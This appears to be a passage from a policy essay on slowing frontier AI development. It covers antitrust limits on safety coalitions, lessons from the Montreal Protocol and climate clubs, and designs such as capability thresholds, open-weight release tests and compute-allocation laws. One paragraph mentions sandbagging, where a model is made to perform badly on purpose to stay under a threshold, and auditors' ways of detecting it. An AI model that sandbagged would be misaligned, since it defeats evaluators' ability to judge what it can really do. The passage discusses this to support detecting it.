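In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that all his proposals favour Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt practices it already follows. Even a rule that applies equally to every company costs little for one that already complies and more for its rivals.

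### Amodei's reply

Amodei has denied that he wants to ban open-weight models or that his proposals would hurt small companies. Axios reported that he wrote in July that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would shield Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also thought a ban would do little against those he fears most, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead he favoured chip controls, limits on distillation and mandatory tests for highly capable models.

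In a post on the social network X in August, Amodei answered the charge of capture directly. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and gave three examples:

- Thresholds: the California safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He said that Anthropic had objected to a lower threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047.
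- Testing: Anthropic has asked the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones.
- Pacing: in the version Anthropic prefers, only the very best models would slow down, while developers that are catching up would face no limit. "This hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers", he wrote, including open-weight developers.

He added that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. Open weights help only somewhat, in his view, since the companies with the most chips can still do the most with a free model. He compared good regulation to courts, which protect the weak better than mob justice does.

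His reply is a good but limited answer to the charge of raising rivals' costs. If an audit costs a frontier company $20 million and an exempt startup nothing, the rule can't drive the startup out of business. The exemption in the California law is not quite complete, because a smaller company that trains a very large model must still publish a basic report on it and notify the state of serious incidents, but these duties are light. A threshold that rose with the frontier would also answer Sacks's objection to a fixed one.

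The reply is less convincing for some other rivals. Chip controls and measures against distillation are meant to raise Chinese developers' costs, and some American startups use distillation too. Amodei's security requirement could also keep the most capable open-weight models off the market. He argues that these measures address real dangers. That may be true, but they still help Anthropic commercially.

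Exempting challengers also does not solve the free-riding problem. Suppose each waiting period under Amodei's proposed law delays the leaders by three months, and an exempt challenger is six months behind. The challenger will catch up after two waiting periods if it learns nothing from the leaders, or after four if half its progress depends on them. Customers may switch to the challenger in the meantime, and if it publishes its weights, anyone can keep using them after the exemption ends.

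Leaders lose more by holding back when challengers are exempt from the rules, but applying the rules to challengers exposes the leaders to accusations of regulatory capture. A threshold based on a model's capabilities reduces this conflict, because the exemption ends before a challenger can undo the leaders' restraint. A legislature can impose such a threshold, but a voluntary coalition has to rely on challengers choosing to join when they reach it, which is when staying out is most profitable.

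Others object that Amodei asks too little of the leaders. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, while Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company can still slow down alone, so Anthropic needed no exemption to postpone its next model. But a company's own decision can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks the promise to stop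 competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the assistance.

Shared safety research is much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint pause. Courts usually judge it by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. A federal law on joint research guarantees this treatment to qualifying projects and can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual loss instead of three times that amount. A 2015 law exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats. Developers can therefore test one another's models or report incidents at fairly low risk, especially if they avoid discussing prices and business plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already on sale. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept them from testing unreleased ones.

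None of these protections clearly covers a limit on the pace of development. The joint research law expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity doesn't necessarily cover development pace, model capabilities or release dates.

A safety justification may not help in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by claiming that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and said the engineers should take such arguments to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would face the same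 difficulty.

Officials have been more welcoming to safety research than to a slowdown. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. A company can already ask the department to review a specific plan. Ferguson might also be open to general guidance, since in December 2024 he voted against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the companies needed no waiver to talk about it.

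AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption for a slowdown from both Congress and federal regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then, four consumers had filed a Sherman Act lawsuit in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since several chief executives can support a slowdown without agreeing to one.

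### How barring rivals changes the legal risk

Leaving rivals out of a pause does not make it legal. Those rivals have little to complain about, because they can win the customers that members give up. Consumers who lose access to better models are more likely to sue. But a barred rival has a stronger case if members share something it needs to compete.

Two Supreme Court decisions show when excluding a competitor from a group can violate antitrust law. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Court held that newspapers sharing a news service had acted illegally by letting members block local competitors from joining. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a group of office suppliers that bought goods together had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the group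 had market power or controlled something its competitors couldn't do without.

An AI coalition of four small companies that share test methods would probably resemble the office suppliers. If the six largest developers controlled the only source of threat warnings, or a certificate that hospitals and banks required, they would be closer to the newspapers. They could lower the risk by selling access to outsiders on fair terms, or by admitting anyone who met a published safety standard. Mondaq advises companies to consider whether a collaboration might exclude rivals, and to adopt safeguards for participation and governance. However, broader membership adds legal risk if the members are limiting their pace, because each new member enlarges the restriction on output.

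### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A coalition's rules are easier to examine than its motives. The steel producers who packed the vote on plastic conduit, for example, seem to have had both safety and commercial motives. A coalition that excludes a developer for safety reasons should be able to say what danger the developer poses and what it could do to get in. The Frontier Model Forum publishes its membership criteria, which is a good sign, although its requirement of frontier capability has more to do with a developer's relevance than with how careful it is. The Forum is less open about what members receive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how members share information.

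Appeal rights matter because a member who judges an applicant may also compete with it, as happened to Hydrolevel. People whose employers don't gain from a refusal should decide the appeal.

Evaluators need similar independence. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic will stay independent if they depend on its money or hope for a job there. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A common fund that assigned evaluators to companies would make an evaluator's income depend less on a favourable report.

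The costs that members accept are evidence of their motives only when compared with their rivals' costs. In the earlier example, the leader paid $1 more per unit and still came out ahead, so a company's support for an expensive rule proves little. Commercial self-interest is a weaker explanation when members lose sales by holding back while outsiders carry on. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example.

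Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, with penalties for companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic therefore accepted more outside scrutiny than its closest competitor did, though the tests would be less of a burden if it was already doing much of the work.

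The easiest way to tell whether a small coalition is justified or mainly serves its members may be to check how it shares safety information. Members may have good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but they can usually tell an outside developer that its model is vulnerable and help it test a repair. If they also withhold the repair, the need to keep the attack secret doesn't explain why.

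## Which membership rules give outsiders a reason to join?

A coalition that shares its safety fixes with everyone protects the public, but gives outsiders less reason to join. Governments faced a similar problem with the ozone layer, which protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it. Still, every country eventually joined their treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

### How the ozone treaty gained its members

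Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols because they were cheap, non-toxic and did not burn. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs destroy the ozone that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how countries tried to phase them out under this treaty. Members originally had to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and richer members later agreed to stop almost completely by the end of 1995.

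Members stopped importing these CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. But they exempted any non-member that could show it was obeying the limits, so a country could avoid the trade restrictions without joining.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to pay these countries' additional costs. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Rich and developing countries each had seven seats on the committee that approved projects, and approval needed a two-thirds majority in both groups.

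Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 initial ratifications, including all the major producers. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the members agreed on the fund. India and China had made clear that they would join only if they received enough money. Membership then grew quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997 and every country by 2009.

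South Korea had a different reason to join. It made about half of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used and could probably have become self-sufficient, and it expected phasing them out to cost far more than the fund would pay. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none. This threat apparently influenced South Korea, which joined in 1992. A year later, the members dropped the idea of a ban because detecting traces of CFCs in so many products would have cost too much.

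The extra time let some developing countries increase their consumption of the main CFCs and related chemicals. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, while it fell by 88 per cent in the European Union. These increases were tolerable because most developing countries had started from a low level and rich countries were cutting so much. An AI coalition that gives a small developer extra time takes a different risk, since a single release may spread a dangerous capability.

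### Why the threat to stop trading worked

In a 1997 paper on trade sanctions, Barrett modelled a treaty whose members refuse to trade with outsiders. He found that this threat can lead every country to join if enough of them do so at the start.

An invented example shows why. Ten countries trade with one another, and each trading relationship is worth 1 to both sides. Obeying the treaty costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own restraint. If k of the other nine countries are members, an outsider can trade only with the 9 − k other outsiders. If it joins, it can trade only with the k members and has to pay 4. Joining is worthwhile when

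k − 4 > 9 − k,

which means that at least seven others must already be members. With six, the country does better by staying out. With nine, it gains 5 by joining.

The number of members also affects whether outsiders believe the threat. If five countries stop trading with five others, each country loses five trading partners. If nine stop trading with one, each member loses one partner and the outsider loses nine. The members lose so little by carrying out the threat that they probably never have to. Barrett (2009) wrote in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that the Montreal sanctions were so credible that members never needed to use them.

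Conditions in the chemical industry made the Montreal Protocol easier to enforce. CFCs travelled in containers that customs officers could inspect, although smugglers still moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Many substitutes turned out cheaper than expected, so obeying the treaty cost countries less than losing their trade would have. Open-weight developers have no comparable substitute for releasing their weights, and customs officers cannot stop people from downloading them.

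Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had an effect. Some economists had argued that treaties like this only record what countries would have done anyway. The comparison doesn't establish how much of the effect came from the trade bans, because the fund, the extra time and the new substitutes all arrived within a few years of one another.

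### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, used an economic model to test whether trade penalties could also hold a climate agreement together. Members of his club set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with 11 tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent.

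With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all of them. But at $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

In the model, a tariff on outsiders gives the United States a reason to join the club. Suppose all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside it. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside, because its exporters would avoid the tariff and it would gain by charging the tariff on goods from the remaining outsiders.

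Stricter membership requirements can reduce what a club achieves. With medium tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because most countries chose to pay the tariff rather than join. Similarly, an AI coalition that required a two-year pause in return for modest benefits might get less restraint than one that required a three-month pause.

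Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would change international trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty. AI sanctions could also hurt the country that imposes them. If the American government kept cheap Chinese models out of its market, American startups that build on those models would bear part of the cost.

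A broad penalty also works better than a narrow one in Nordhaus's model. Tariffs based only on the carbon emitted in making each import had little effect, partly because countries export little from some of the dirtiest industries. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. Likewise, an open-weight developer that gives its model away has few sales to lose if a coalition bars the model. Its parent company may have much more to lose if the penalty also covers its cloud services or access to chips.

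Paying outsiders to join can lead to repeated bargaining over how to divide the gains. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer, so no division lasts. Nordhaus therefore left such payments out of his club, though he would excuse very poor countries from its obligations. The ozone fund avoided some of this bargaining because it paid only the extra cost of complying, rather than trying to divide the treaty's benefits.

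### Why the incentive has to come before the release

Members of the ozone treaty could be patient with a country that missed its targets, because expelling it and cutting off its supplies could still have reduced the next year's emissions, though it could not have removed the CFCs already released. When Russia, Latvia and Lithuania missed their targets, the other members considered the reasons and recommended financial help. An AI safety coalition may have less room for patience, because if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, most of the harm may follow from that single breach.

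Suppose a developer expects to make $50 million from releasing such a model. Its membership of a coalition is worth $1 million a month, and it expects to remain in business for two more years. Expulsion would cost it $24 million, so the threat would not stop the release. If it had also left a $30 million deposit with the coalition, expulsion would cost it $54 million, and it would do better to wait. But few startups could afford such a deposit, so requiring one to make members reliable would keep many startups out.

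A coalition can instead provide the benefit one model at a time. It might issue a certificate, or introduce the developer to large customers, only after an evaluator has examined the model the developer plans to release. The developer then has a reason to submit the model for testing while the coalition can still affect the outcome.

The table compares eight rules by the kind of exclusion they reduce, who pays for them and how someone could check compliance.

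| Rule | Exclusion it reduces | Who pays | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with capability or revenue | From the rules, as a developer grows | Developers above the threshold | Accounts, training records and tests |
| Minimum participation | None directly; it protects early signatories | Members, once the duties begin | Signatures and each signatory's capability |
| Free tests and safety tools | From the benefits | Members or a government | Evaluators compare the tested and released models |
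| Observer seats | From the decisions, in part | The coalition | Published agendas and reasons |
| Purchasing conditions | From customers, for anyone who meets the standard | Developers and buyers | A certificate for each model version |
| Release tests for open weights | From the rules, without banning open release | Developers, perhaps with public help | Tests on modified copies before release |
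| Antitrust protection for open releases | From the benefits, for those who build on the models | Leading developers | Independent evaluators and a public schedule |
| A domestic law for frontier companies | From the rules, within that country | Frontier companies | Auditors working inside the companies |

### Duties that grow with the developer

California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those it uses to fine-tune the model. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

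The thresholds are easy to understand, and officials can check revenue in a company's accounts. The thresholds also spare a startup the cost of writing a full safety framework before it has many customers. But a startup that distils a frontier model could stay below both thresholds while its own model gains the abilities the law was written to address.

Applying full duties to every developer would close that gap but force many harmless projects to shut down. If the duties depended instead on what a model can do, a weak model from even a rich university would stay exempt, while a five-person company would have to test a model that could break into hospital networks.

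One version of such a threshold moves with the frontier. Suppose the best model scores 100 on an index of ability, and the law covers every model within six points of the best, so the threshold is 94. If leaders improve by one point a month, the threshold rises to 96 after two months, and a model that scores 95 becomes exempt. The law would then never cover most of the industry. If the leaders paused, the threshold would stay at 94, and followers would come under the law as they caught up.

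But the model that scores 95 is no safer in its third month, because it can still do everything that made it worth testing. A threshold based on danger should therefore rise only when people become better protected, for instance because software companies have fixed the weaknesses such a model could exploit. Legislators could use the moving index to decide which companies write long reports, and a fixed list of dangerous abilities to decide which models need a test before release.

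Both versions depend on accurate measurements. With a margin of error as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking's, it could be hard to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. A general index can also miss a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. And an open-weight model's score may rise after release as users fine-tune it or give it better tools.

Developers could also make a model perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that auditors could train a suspect model further on the relevant tasks to find out what it can really do. They could also use AI to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Some tests would have to stay private so that developers could not prepare for them.

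A sudden increase in duties at a threshold can also give companies a reason to stay just below it. For example, a company will aim to do so if the added duties would cost it $20 million and the extra ability is worth only $15 million. This is good if the company builds a weaker model, but bad if it just hides what its model can do. Increasing duties in smaller steps gives companies less to gain from hiding.

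### Starting only when enough have signed

Under a minimum-participation clause, members have no obligations until enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This meant no country had to bear the cost of the treaty almost alone.

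In the six-developer example with leakage, restraint was worthwhile only with five members. If the agreement took effect only once five developers had signed, the first four would not risk holding back for nothing. An AI coalition should base this minimum on capability as well as the number of signatures, since ten startups cannot make up for a missing frontier company.

However, the clause gives a reluctant developer more bargaining power. If the coalition has four members and needs five for its rules to take effect, the next developer can demand an exemption in return for signing. If every remaining developer waits for a better offer, the rules never take effect and developers keep building more capable models.

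Members can reduce this risk by accepting a small duty at once and a larger one when others join. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent whatever other countries did, and by 30 per cent if the United States and other industrialised countries did the same. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar arrangement in which the United States would tighten its limits if China introduced comparable rules and could loosen them if China accelerated.

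### Tests, tools and a seat at the meeting

A startup may be willing to test its model but unable to pay for specialists in biological weapons or network attacks. Free testing would help, as the ozone fund did, by covering the extra cost of complying. In the six-developer example, a small, weak developer needed only about a tenth as much club benefit as a frontier developer. Helping small companies may therefore be a cheap way to enlarge a coalition.

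The help could include legal advice. According to Just Security, antitrust law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let security researchers directly contact counterparts at other companies, and such contact may be even harder for startups that can afford less legal work. A government institute that tested models and passed on the warnings would spare startups some of these contacts with competitors.

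*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier companies to release small models analogous to their large ones. University researchers and startups could then study these models themselves without getting access to the most capable ones. The small models would be of little help in studying dangers that appear only in larger models.

A developer can accept a free test, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. The institute could require every applicant to agree beforehand to delay release by, say, 60 days after a bad result. But if the condition is too strict, the developers with the most to hide won't apply. Free tests therefore work best on developers that are careless because they lack money or expertise, and do much less to restrain those that know the danger and accept it.

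Observer seats require even less. If an open-weight developer could not meet a proposed monitoring rule, it could object before members adopted the rule, and they might require a stronger test before release instead. The developer would also learn why members considered a capability dangerous, and could then decide not to publish a similar model.

Observers cannot block a bad rule, so members may use observer seats to make an unfair process look open. Developing countries had much more power over the ozone fund because no vote could pass without the support of two-thirds of them. A coalition could similarly require rules about open weights to have the support of most open-weight members and most closed-weight members. Either group could then block a rule that the other considers essential.

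### Using customers as leverage

Governments, hospitals and banks could agree to buy only AI systems that have passed certain safety tests. This would make compliance profitable for developers that want those customers. If a developer makes $30 million from them and the tests cost it $5 million, it has a good reason to take part even if nobody can compel it. The coalition should let non-members qualify for these sales too, so that buyers reward safety rather than membership. The ozone treaty similarly exempted non-members that obeyed its limits from its trade restrictions.

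The condition is hard to apply to everything that contains or depends on a model. The Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and reported that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models. A hospital might buy certified software without knowing that the supplier had modified an untested model to build it. If the supplier used the model only to write code, the finished product might contain no sign of it. Members of the ozone treaty faced the same difficulty with electronics made using CFCs.

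Purchasing conditions also don't constrain people who run a model on their own machines, including criminals. The conditions can still discourage a dangerous release if the developer values its reputation with large customers. A Beijing startup that mainly wants downloads would lose less from a damaged reputation than Microsoft or Mistral would.

### Release tests for open weights

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models freely but require stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm increases. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, the developer could check applicants and give the weights only to approved researchers, as some medical databases do with patient data. Others could experiment with the model on a controlled server without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to release under any of these arrangements.

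This rule would open the coalition to a developer that refuses to keep all its weights private but accepts limits on a few models. It requires a common test because companies now make very different decisions. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher on a set of general tests. These scores don't establish that R1 was equally dangerous, but neither company could settle that question for the other with its own undisclosed or informal standard.

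An evaluator would have to examine what a modified copy of a model could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Researchers are developing safeguards that resist removal and methods for erasing dangerous knowledge, but Özcan and colleagues describe this work as early and uncertain. A developer should not get permission to publish a model just for using one of these techniques.

The tests would also have to be fair to open-weight developers. Microsoft's (2026) open letter argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. This is a good reason to test both types, but open weights still call for a stricter decision because nobody can recall them after release.

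Controlled access has a similar weakness, because one approved researcher could leak the weights to everyone. Delays could also drive developers away. If an evaluator takes four months to examine a model and rivals release a better one every three months, an open-weight developer may decide that approval will come too late to be useful. The coalition could promise a decision within a few weeks and pay for enough evaluators to meet that deadline.

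### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours competition in AI, proposed that Congress give frontier companies the legal protection they want so that they can cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. To qualify, a company would have to agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had approved them.

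The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release theirs irregularly. A startup cannot plan a product around a release that may never come. If American companies released models on a schedule, the startup could build on them, and companies with servers would compete to offer them cheaply. The startup would get some benefit from the leaders' agreement without having to join it.

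The proposal could also reduce leakage. If customers can already download a tested model that does most of what they need, fewer of them will turn to an untested one when the leaders hold back a more capable system. But the leaders would be giving away models that they might have kept selling.

But the institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be suitable. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and old or limited enough to reveal little of their developers' most valuable work. If Chinese developers get closer to the frontier, the models needed to compete with them may become too dangerous to release. Every developer could also learn from the published weights, so the trade might help the outsiders the coalition was trying to slow down.

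A fixed release schedule could also put pressure on evaluators. A company that would lose its antitrust protection by missing a release would have a strong reason to dispute a bad result. The law should let the company miss the date without penalty when a model fails its evaluation, but then a company that disliked the bargain might submit models it expected to fail. The law could require the company in that case to publish an older model that had already passed. The antitrust protection covers cooperation on safety and security, so it would not necessarily allow companies to jointly limit the pace of development.

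### A law that binds the frontier

A government can make frontier companies obey whether or not they want to join. The AI Futures Project offers several tentative designs for the United States. One would require each frontier company to spend at least 70 per cent of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable. Auditors with about the same access as employees would check how each company used its chips.

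The company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety research. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each experiment concerns safety, because a company has little to gain from secretly improving its models if it must share the improvement with its rivals. Small developers would receive the safety research free. Reserving so much computing power for customers should also leave fewer unserved buyers for outsiders. However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

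Another design would limit total risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government might set a maximum of 1 per cent a month. Companies could then go faster when they found a safer method. But the estimates would depend on judgement, and the AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Smaller companies without political allies would have particular reason to prefer a rule about computing power, which is easier to apply equally.

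None of these designs controls developers abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from them. If the lead is six months, this implies that about half of China's progress depends on American companies, which matches the middle of the estimates for pass-through. A domestic law could therefore give the United States about a year to persuade China to adopt similar rules.

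The group also considered a law that would let companies use a model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. But if the law covered only frontier companies, an exempt startup could subscribe to a leader's newest model and use it for AI research months before the leader was allowed to. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to anyone doing advanced AI research with a new model, including companies too small to have built it.
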